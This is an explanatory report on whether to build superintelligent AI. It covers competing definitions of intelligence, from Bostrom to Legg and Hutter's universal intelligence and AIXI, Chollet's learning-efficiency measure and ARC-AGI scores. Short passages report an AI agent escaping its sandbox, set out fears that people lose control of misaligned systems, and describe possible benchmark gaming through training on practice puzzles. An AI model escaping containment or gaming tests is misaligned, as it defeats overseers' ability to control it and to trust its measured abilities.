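# Whether to build AI that surpasses human intelligence, and what "intelligence" means in the argument

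## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do what people do with their minds, such as understand language, prove theorems, write programs and plan. For most of the field's history, computers outperformed people only at narrow tasks. Several companies now say they intend to build systems more intelligent than any human, and people who have thought hard about this disagree on whether it is wise. Some expect such systems to bring cures, knowledge and wealth that people could not produce alone. Others expect people to lose control of them, perhaps permanently.

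The question is whether it is wise to create machines that surpass human brains, given that such machines need not be anything like human beings. People who hear "smarter than us" tend to picture a very clever person, and so assume the machine would have a clever person's ambitions, blind spots and decency, though there may be no reason it would.

### From Turing to Bostrom

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and would eventually take control. Muehlhauser quotes the remark in a timeline of such ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012).

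I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*). Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones. Good expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI and each round makes the next one faster. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he held that the survival of man depends on building one early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

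The philosopher Nick Bostrom replaced Good's word with "superintelligence". In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) used it for an intellect of general ability that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". The better-known definition, from Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name and quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), is an intellect that far outperforms humans at mental work in "virtually all domains of interest". The 2014 definition is looser because it refers to "humans" rather than the best brains and to "virtually all" domains rather than every significant one, so a machine with a few odd failings could still qualify. Bostrom also left open how a superintelligence works and whether it has any subjective experience. This report uses the 2014 definition from here on.

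*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, outlines the book's three kinds of superintelligence, which are speed, collective and quality. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. If it were ten thousand times faster, it would do a year's work in about 53 minutes, and waiting a day for a colleague's reply would be like waiting 27 years. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, as if a million competent programmers each checked a different page of the same program and pooled what they found. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, the whole must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains, so an ordinary large company doesn't qualify. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. The usual comparison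 is with other animals. More chimpanzees, or faster ones, would presumably never prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

Speeding up one mind doesn't have the same effect as adding more minds. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom nevertheless argued that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, since a fast mind or a large collective could work on designing a better mind. This works only if minds at our level, unlike those of chimpanzees, are already good enough to do the designing.

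### What "surpassing humans" can mean

Human abilities vary enormously, so a claim that a machine surpasses humans is incomplete unless we know which humans and at what tasks. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, find that companies don't specify which humans they mean in their own definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine with roughly human breadth of ability. OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work"; Google defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. In both definitions, "humans" could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, add that writers often use AGI and superintelligence interchangeably.

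A group at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, has been more careful. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use AGI for a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They reserve ASI, artificial superintelligence, for one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Four standards of comparison, each applied narrowly or broadly, give eight different claims:

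| Surpassing | In some domains | In virtually all domains |
|---|---|---|
| a typical adult | a home chess computer of the 1980s | a system a little beyond DeepMind's "AGI" |
| the best individual | AlphaGo, at the board game Go | Good's ultraintelligent machine |
| the best team | AlphaFold, at predicting the shapes of proteins | DeepMind's "ASI" |
| humanity as a whole | a proof that mathematicians had sought and not found | a system to whose work all people together could add nothing |

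The left-hand column is familiar and not very alarming by itself. The disagreement is about the right-hand column, where the rows have different consequences. A machine that beat a typical adult at nearly everything would upset the labour market, but it would not obviously be able to defy a government, which can set thousands of specialists to work against it. Fears of losing control are therefore mostly about machines in the two lower rows, or very many copies of a machine in the upper ones. Surveys have used other combinations of whom a machine must beat and how broadly. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), in one question, asked experts about machines that greatly surpass "every human in most professions", which means outperforming even the best people, but not in every profession.

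What people can do also depends on their tools. A mathematician with a computer outdoes one without, and a mathematician with a good AI system outdoes both. Tiwari (2026) reports in *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI* that OpenAI has described superintelligence as outperforming the smartest humans even when AI assists them. Genewein and colleagues saw that the comparison needs some limit on tools, since people could otherwise match any ASI by building one and asking it. They therefore limited people to the technology of an arbitrary date, 2010. Their ASI must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with that technology, and must do it perhaps ten times faster.

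### Why the machine need not resemble a person

These standards don't require a humanlike mind, and the differences between brains and computers give reasons to expect something else. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a common processor runs at two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than 120 metres a second, while light in an optical link travels about two million times faster. These figures compare parts rather than whole minds, and a brain makes up for slow parts by running billions of them at once. Good credited computers with a millionfold advantage in pulse rate but still concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel".

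Copying may be the larger difference. A surgeon's skill takes many years to acquire and is lost when the surgeon dies, but the owner of a program can copy it along with everything it has learned. Each copy starts out "fully-fledged", as Bostrom put it in 2009. Genewein and colleagues add that operators can halt a copy, store it and restart it on a different computer. Identical copies can also pool what they learn directly, by averaging the numerical adjustments that training makes to each of them, whereas people have to compress their experience into speech and writing. Memory differs just as much, since a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, can take in several books within seconds.

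Biological brains still have some advantages. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, while companies are now building computing centres that draw a gigawatt. Genewein and colleagues grant that analogue computation, which brains use, could in principle be more efficient. They also relay the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that the limits on human communication are partly an advantage. People can think far more than they can say, so they have to form compact models of the world and of one another. A machine without that limit might never need to, and might form quite different abstractions.

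How alien the machine would be depends on how people build it. Bostrom describes methods ranging from techniques with no biological model to the emulation of a scanned human brain. Good guessed that man would probably construct the first machine "in his own image", but declined to guess what principles later machines, designed by machines, would follow. Present systems fall somewhere in between. They learn largely from human writing and handle human concepts well, but they run on hardware with all the unhuman properties just described. Whether such a machine would feel anything affects how people ought to treat it, but has hardly any bearing on what it could do to them.

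### Who is building them, and what their agents can do

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, states its purpose most plainly. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "Before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company", and judged humanity "close to building digital superintelligence". *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* quotes the first statement and treats the essay as an attempt to persuade as well as inform. Microsoft has announced a "humanist superintelligence", which is meant to exceed human performance while remaining in people's service. Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left it in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only goal is superintelligence. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has spoken of AI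 smarter than almost all humans at almost all things. All of these people have money and reputation at stake, which is a reason to look at what the systems do as well as what their makers promise.

AI systems do much of their work as agents. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, rather than only answering questions. An agent told to repair a program, for example, reads the files, makes changes, runs tests and tries again. Genewein and colleagues list some results from 2026. AI systems translated a program of half a million lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks, found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, and constructed a proof that the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force applied, can break down in finite time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and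 colleagues, 2025) proposed comparing models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take people. METR, the organisation behind the paper, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It has since reported that models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The left-hand column of the table is filling up quickly, including its last row.

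Agents also do things nobody asked for. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment it was supposed to stay in. An AI system is misaligned if it has goals or behaviour that the people responsible for it did not intend and would not want. Misalignment can be anything from a trivial nuisance to a disaster. The worst outcome is called an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that machines might cause extinction because their preferences conflict with our existence, or incidentally because they do not care about it.

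### Why the verdict depends on the definition

The argument against building a superintelligence is that it would be more intelligent than people, that greater intelligence would give it greater power, and that its goals might differ from ours. On this view, the benefits would not make up for the danger, so somebody should hold back from building it, and somebody must have the standing to make that decision. The argument for building it disputes one or more of these steps.

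The meaning of "intelligence" affects nearly every step of the argument. If it means the ability to reach goals, intelligence implies power almost by definition, and the main question is what the goals would be. If it means whatever mental tests measure in people, the link to power needs evidence, since the people with the highest scores do not generally hold the most power. If it means speed at learning new things, what a machine can do today is a poor guide to what it could do next month. If there are several kinds of intelligence, or if it belongs more to societies than to individual minds, "more intelligent than humanity" may not correspond to a point on any scale. Bostrom's essay counted wisdom as part of intelligence, and the more wisdom the definition includes, the stranger a superintelligence with terrible goals sounds. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the argument for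 risk has to assume that superintelligence does not imply benevolence, an assumption that a Kantian tradition in ethics denies.

The most common mistake is to change the meaning of "intelligence" partway through the argument. Someone may use exam scores to establish the first link, then treat the second as obvious because they now define intelligence as the power to get what one wants. Each step is reasonable under its own definition, but the two don't form a valid argument because the definitions differ. An optimist can make the same mistake by citing AlphaFold's contribution to biology as a reason to build general AI. AlphaFold is superhuman in a single domain, so its success shows, if anything, how much may be possible without generality.

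Even a decision to hold back requires a definition of intelligence. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and loosen them as safety methods improve. They wrote that if building superintelligence meant that people lost control of their future, they would prefer not to build it at all. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should lie or who would check. They favour perplexity as the measure, a score of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity may track the quality of a model's thinking, but it does not change when a company runs the model ten times faster or runs a million copies of it.

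## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many settings

Many researchers define intelligence by what a system gets done, unlike OpenAI, which uses perplexity scores. The most fully developed definition of this kind comes from two computer scientists who also helped write DeepMind's report on the path from AGI to ASI. In that report, Genewein and colleagues treat the theory behind the definition as describing the endpoint of the scale of machine intelligence.

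### One definition from seventy

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, listed some 70 definitions, about half of them by psychologists and the rest from dictionaries, professional bodies and AI researchers. They range from "the capacity to acquire capacity" to the psychologist Edwin Boring's remark that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. Three features recurred. Intelligence is a property of an agent dealing with an environment, it involves succeeding at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts when goals and environments change. Legg and Hutter combined these features to define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

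The definition deliberately omits learning, reasoning and planning. An agent without them would fail in many environments, so the definition covers them indirectly, and it leaves room for abilities that no human has. Other omissions matter more to the argument about superintelligence. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, considered judgement or "good sense" central to intelligence, and the psychologist Stoddard included the social value of what a person undertakes. A definition built from the most common features of other definitions leaves these out, and this one does not consider whether a goal is worth achieving.

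### The formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the sentence into an equation:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score, which they call its universal intelligence. π is the agent, meaning any rule that determines the next action from everything that has happened so far. A program or a person pressing buttons can be such a rule. μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and pays a dollar to a player who has guessed the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one. An intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. Because the agent may not understand language, rewards take the place of instructions, as they do in training a dog.

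V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how many turns are counted. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 a turn from the start, while another explores for 80 turns at 0.2 a turn and then earns 1.0 a turn from then on. After 100 turns the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter did not want the definition to include a parameter for how to weigh early rewards against later ones, so they required that the total reward in any environment be at most 1. This makes the timing of rewards part of the environment.

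K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string generally has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity. Σ adds up weight times reward for every computable environment, of which there are infinitely many.

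The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores very low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A trivial program that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue. A program that looks two rewards ahead scores higher still. For example, it will climb a playground slide, which brings no immediate reward, because sliding down brings a large one. A program that looks only at the next reward mostly sits at the bottom.

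The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter first described in 2000. AIXI begins by giving every computable environment its weight, 2^(−K(μ)), then shifts weight towards the environments that best predict its observations. It considers every possible future and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run this procedure, so AIXI serves as a standard for comparison rather than a design. Finding K requires finding the shortest program with a given output, and there is no general method for telling whether a candidate program will ever stop. Even if K were known for every environment, the calculation over all possible futures would be infeasible in practice.

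### Why simple environments count for more

According to the well-known "no free lunch" theorem, no method outperforms any other when we average evenly over all possible problems. Some critics concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem assumes even weights, while their measure gives some environments more weight than others. This is correct, but it means that one agent can be more intelligent overall than another only because the weights are uneven, so the choice of weights needs a defence.

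Their defence is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58 next, yet 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. If intelligent agents favour simple explanations, a measure of intelligence should on average reward them for doing so.

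The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome judging decisions across a wide range of environments but reject giving simpler environments more weight. They know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and they add that people differ enormously in what they call simple. Machine learning has good arguments for favouring simplicity, but these concern what is easy to compute and what generalises reliably from limited data, not what is true. The objection is stronger against the weights as a description of the world than as a way of scoring agents, since an agent that misses simple patterns is a poor candidate for intelligence on anyone's view.

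### A ranking that flips

Even someone who accepts Occam's razor has to choose the language in which a program's length is measured, which the theory calls the reference machine. Chess is a very simple environment only if the language has a built-in command for it. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another by using a translator of fixed length, so changing the reference machine changes the complexity K by at most a constant. For many purposes this constant is small enough to ignore. A few hundred bits make little difference to a string with a complexity of a million bits.

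This definition does little to help us compare agents. Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, a specialist (A) and an all-rounder (B).

| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | First machine: K and weight | Second machine: K and weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1, giving 1/2 | 3, giving 1/8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2, giving 1/4 | 1, giving 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3, giving 1/8 | 2, giving 1/4 |

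Under the first machine, A scores 0.45 + 0.025 + 0.0125 = 0.4875 and B scores 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.475, so A is slightly more intelligent. Under the second, A scores 0.1125 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.1875 and B scores 0.0625 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.5125, so B is far ahead, though neither agent has changed. The values of K differ by at most two bits between the machines, but a two-bit difference multiplies or divides a weight by four, and the shortest programs dominate the sum.

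Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that rankings could change like this, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how badly AIXI itself can perform when someone picks an unlucky or malicious reference machine. The reference machine determines AIXI's prior, the weight AIXI gives each environment before seeing any evidence.

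For any rule of behaviour that a program can follow, however silly, there is an environment that is exactly like the ordinary world until the agent breaks the rule, and then gives zero reward forever. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell. The reference machine can be chosen so that this environment has a very short program and AIXI starts out, say, 99% sure of living in it. This environment and the ordinary world look the same while AIXI obeys the rule, so no observation ever lowers the 99%. Breaking the rule offers at most a 1% chance of any reward, so AIXI obeys as long as it expects obedience to bring more than about 1% of the maximum reward, and it never learns that the punishment isn't real. If the rule is to predict every third digit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong, the supposedly perfect agent is right a third of the time, while coin flips would be right half the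 time.

They call this a dogmatic prior. It means that an AIXI built on one reference machine can get as close as we like to the lowest possible score when measured on another. Any computable rule of behaviour, even doing nothing, gets close to the highest possible score on some reference machine.

Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. Wherever two agents first act differently, for each agent there is a computable environment that from then on rewards it and gives the other nothing. We therefore cannot rank agents' intelligence by counting only the clear cases, where one agent does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, because there are none.

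A second response is to exclude the bad machines as unnatural, which they plainly are, but nobody has found a principle that picks out the natural ones. One attempt weighted machines by how easily they simulate each other and looked for a stable distribution, but no such distribution exists. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, propose that a fair machine should treat rewards and punishments symmetrically, which narrows the choice but doesn't determine a single machine. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) also treats symmetry as a candidate, but acknowledges that intrinsically desirable properties of a reference machine remain hard to find.

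According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), adding a good exploration method to AIXI also eases the problem. But one exploring agent that Leike and Hutter discuss must sometimes take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. And improving the agent does not make the score less dependent on the machine.

The theory is universal in that it covers every computable environment, but it does not supply one ranking of all agents. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Alexander and Hutter suggest that this could be a feature, since there may be many kinds of intelligence, each with a suitable reference machine for measuring it, even one for chess on which Deep Blue would presumably do very well. The lack of a single ranking matters less for deciding whether to build a superintelligence, because that decision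 depends on how the system would perform in markets, laboratories, computer networks and politics, rather than on its average performance across all computable environments. People can weight those settings directly, provided that they say how and why.

### A rival definition

In the review *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) asks whether another definition would work better for comparing people with machines. Chen borrows four tests from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A good definition should be close to what people already mean by the word, exact, fruitful for science and simple. Chen applies these tests to six accounts of intelligence: IQ scores, complex problem-solving, maximising reward, adapting to environments, learning efficiently and predicting.

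Chen groups the 2007 definition with definitions of intelligence as adaptation and finds it too broad. Some viruses infect several host species and tardigrades survive freezing, but few people consider either intelligent. Chen also objects that a focus on adaptation undervalues planning, and that nobody can test an agent in every environment. The first two objections apply more to the general idea of adaptation than to the formula. A virus would fail in nearly all of the formula's environments, and an agent that cannot plan never climbs the slide.

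Chen ranks prediction best of the six but finds that it isn't enough alone. Two people may both foresee rain, but only one may take an umbrella. Chen therefore prefers to define intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction", and calls this the Extended Predictive Hypothesis. Chen divides prediction into a slow, deliberate kind and a fast, reactive kind, as when someone jumps out of the way of a truck. Benefiting from a prediction depends on thinking of many possible actions and judging how good their results would be.

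This is a useful reminder that success by luck doesn't show intelligence, but it probably doesn't avoid the older problems. "Benefit" plays much the same role as reward, and Chen accepts that an observer's own opinions affect what counts as a benefit. Someone also has to choose the simulated worlds used in the proposed tests.

### Rewards, costs and tests

The formula treats reward as part of the environment, whereas what people find rewarding depends on their own wants. Chen points out that a child who dislikes marshmallows will do badly in an experiment that uses marshmallows as the reward, and that hunger and tiredness are separate wants that do not trade off on one scale. Legg and Hutter partly agree. They say that, strictly, the universe does not give rewards, and that a reward is an interpretation of the state of things, as pain is in a person. But an agent with full control of its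 own rewards could give itself the maximum, much as people take drugs. A more accurate model would place a separate goal system between the agent and the environment, but they treat it as part of the environment for convenience. That is a fair reply about the mathematics, and it also confirms that the score measures how well an agent serves a goal it has been given. Philosophers dispute whether an agent of this kind could come to judge the goal itself.

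Others object that the formula ignores the resources an intelligent system uses. Many definitions mention limited resources. In a survey of specialists that Chen cites, 56% endorsed the AI researcher Pei Wang's definition, the most popular of nine, which requires an intelligent system to adapt "with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) derives lower bounds on the energy an intelligent system must use, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes reporting efficiency under stated conditions instead of a universal score.

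Legg and Hutter reply that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They are right about the definition, because if cost were part of intelligence, an unchanged program would become more intelligent whenever chips got cheaper. On the trends that Genewein and colleagues describe, work that needs a billion dollars of computing today would need just under a thousand dollars' worth in ten years. But cost greatly affects what people can build, and the formula does not account for it.

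The last objection is that the measure is unusable, because K is not computable and so no one can calculate a real system's score. Legg and Hutter respond by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, which no finite set of tests can establish. If they had defined it as one that passes the available tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. A practical test of intelligence would generate environments from random programs, try the agent in each and weight the results, using a substitute for K that also counts a program's running time. An earlier test that used such a substitute asked people to continue sequences of graded complexity, such as a, d, g, j. It gave reasonable results, but it tested prediction and not action. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness,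 2011) takes up the harder task of testing action, while granting that a practical test is not straightforward.

Until somebody completes it, people will use stand-ins such as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well. Legg and Hutter reviewed a compression test of this sort in 2007 and doubted that a powerful compressor would easily translate into a general-purpose intelligence.

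### What this means for building one

The formula for Υ does not refer to human beings. An IQ score places a person relative to other people, so it is of little use for measuring intelligence above that of the best of them, while the Υ scale continues up to AIXI, which has the highest possible score. AIXI is uncomputable, but Leike and Hutter proved that computable programs can come as close to its score as we like. Their proof relies on a table of AIXI's early moves, which nobody knows how to fill in, so it shows that such programs exist without showing that anyone could build one. Nobody knows where people fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter suspected that humans might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specialises in handling the human senses.

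The machine need not have anything like a human mind either. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, and argued from this that behaviour does not prove intelligence. Legg and Hutter's definition does not depend on how the machine works inside, so consciousness, emotion and understanding count only so far as they change what an agent achieves.

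On this view, greater intelligence means greater success whatever the goal, within the limits of what anyone can predict. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI has a counterpart that seeks the lowest reward instead of the highest, and that getting the lowest is exactly as hard as getting the highest. Alexander and Hutter describe such pairs in general. Both agents are equally ingenious but pursue opposite goals, and under a symmetric reference machine their intelligence scores are equal in size but opposite in sign.

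A result in the same paper raises a problem for using the score to gauge danger. Under a symmetric machine, an agent that ignores its rewards scores zero. This would include a system that pursued a fixed goal of its own with great skill, whatever its makers rewarded. Such a system might be highly intelligent under the wording of the original definition, since it would achieve its goal in a wide range of environments, but the formula would give it the same score as a machine that did nothing.

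## Intelligence as efficient learning

Legg and Hutter's formula counts an agent's rewards in full, even if its makers programmed the right moves into it. The AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill in this way. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can make a system highly skilled at a task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone doesn't show that a system is intelligent. He proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency instead, which means how little experience a system needs to become good at a task that nobody prepared it for.

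### Skill that somebody paid for

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion because engineers had put years of chess knowledge and a very fast search into it. AlphaZero, a later program from DeepMind, started with little more than the rules and learned by playing millions of games against itself. A person can learn the rules in an afternoon and play a recognisable game after a few dozen attempts. Either program would easily beat that person, but neither could then play draughts, which the person could learn the same evening. When people play chess well, we credit them with general intelligence because we know that nobody built them for chess. Chollet argues that we can't infer general intelligence from a program's skill in the same way, because that skill may reflect the intelligence of its builders.

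Chollet's definition depends on three quantities. A system's priors are what it knows about a task before it starts, from its designers or, in a person, from evolution. Its experience is the new information about the task it gains while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much the situations it must handle differ from those it learned from. If a test repeats the training examples, the difficulty is zero, since a table of remembered answers would pass. Roughly, the score divides generalisation difficulty by the sum of priors and experience, and averages the result over a range of tasks. Suppose a person and a program become equally good at an equally difficult game, but the person needed a thousand units of information and the program a million. By this score, the person is a thousand times as intelligent with respect to that game.

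Chollet's measure depends on the choice of tasks, just as Legg and Hutter's depends on the choice of reference machine. Chollet chose tasks that people can do, so he measures a humanlike intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, one speaker doubts that "the sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. That seems right, because an elderly scholar who learns new things slowly but still solves problems that no one else can solve is intelligent in an ordinary sense of the word. Learning efficiency still matters to the argument about superintelligence because it affects what a machine could do next.

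### Puzzles without instructions

Along with the definition, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule and requires only "core knowledge", the psychologists' term for what people grasp very early in life, such as that objects persist. In 2020 the best of 913 teams in a contest solved about 20% of the puzzles, by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Scores rose sharply from late 2024, once language models could reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from March 2025, takes people about five minutes a puzzle instead of thirty seconds. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2% on it,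 according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

Developers may have achieved part of that rise in the way Chollet described, by training models on large numbers of practice puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded and which runs the tests, explains the method in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A developer asks a model to invent and solve similar puzzles, keeps the solutions verified as correct, trains the model on them and repeats the process, which can produce millions of practice puzzles. The Foundation believes this happened with both tests, deliberately or not. In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 matched the puzzles' code numbers to the correct colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the colour code.

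The third test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and on each turn presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The player has to experiment, infer the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it, over several levels that build on one another. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. To check that two games differed enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

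Only 25 of the games are public. The Foundation keeps the others secret and made them deliberately different, because someone who knows a game can build the answer into a machine. It demonstrated this by releasing a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying people's actions. Researchers at Duke University used three public games to develop a subtler form of help called a harness, which is software that manages a model's memory and tools. Its benefits carried over unevenly to games they had not seen, raising Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in one case and leaving it at 0% in another.

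### Which humans set the standard

A score on ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a machine needs with the number people needed. To find the human figure, the Foundation invited members of the public to 90-minute sessions in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. Its paper reports 486 people and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 people. About ten people tried each game, once each, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it.

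This is all the Foundation means when it describes the games as "100% solvable by humans". All ten people who tried the public game r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. Across the 25 public games, which are easier than the secret ones, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

For each level a machine completes, its score is the number of actions people need divided by the number the machine needs, squared. If people need 10 actions, a machine that needs 20 gets 25% and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Without the squaring, these scores would be 50% and 10%, which the Foundation thought too generous to blind trial and error. In official runs, the testers stop a machine when it reaches five times the median number of actions people need. They would stop the slower machine after 50 actions, when completing the level would earn it only 4%. Later levels count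 for more, so in a five-level game the first level contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third.

ARC Prize originally based the human figure for each level on the second-best player, a demanding standard. It gave two reasons for changing the rules. In at least one game, an unlucky early choice could put the minimum number of actions out of reach, however well someone played afterwards. Also, no level could score more than 100%, so excellent play on other levels couldn't make up for a single weak one. The human figure is now that of the median player among those who completed the level, and a level can score up to 115%, though a whole game still can't exceed 100%. A player who easily beats the human figure on the first four levels of five, but needs 11 actions on the last where the standard is 10, would score 94% for the game under the old cap and 100% under the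 new one. Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

The new standard is still not that of a typical adult, because the median on a hard level comes from the few people who got that far. But there is also a bias toward more moves. Players earned $5 for solving a game and nothing extra for solving it in few moves, so they may well have pressed keys to see what would happen instead of stopping to think.

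### From half a percent to full marks

At the launch in March 2026, the Foundation tested four frontier models (the most capable at the time), and none reached 1%. Two newer models scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, but scores rose after that.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the four at launch | 0.50% |
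| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Changes in the test conditions explain some of this. The official setup used to discard a model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol, keeping its reasoning and summarising older material, and the score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet replied that harnesses made for the test are not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer are fair, even if they make it harder to compare different companies' models.

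The Foundation now tests models both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the 55 games the Foundation uses for commercial models with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. The adapter seems to give a fairer comparison with people, who also remember their reasoning between moves. But even the lower score is more than a hundred times the best score in March. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also needed the adapter for its 100% score.

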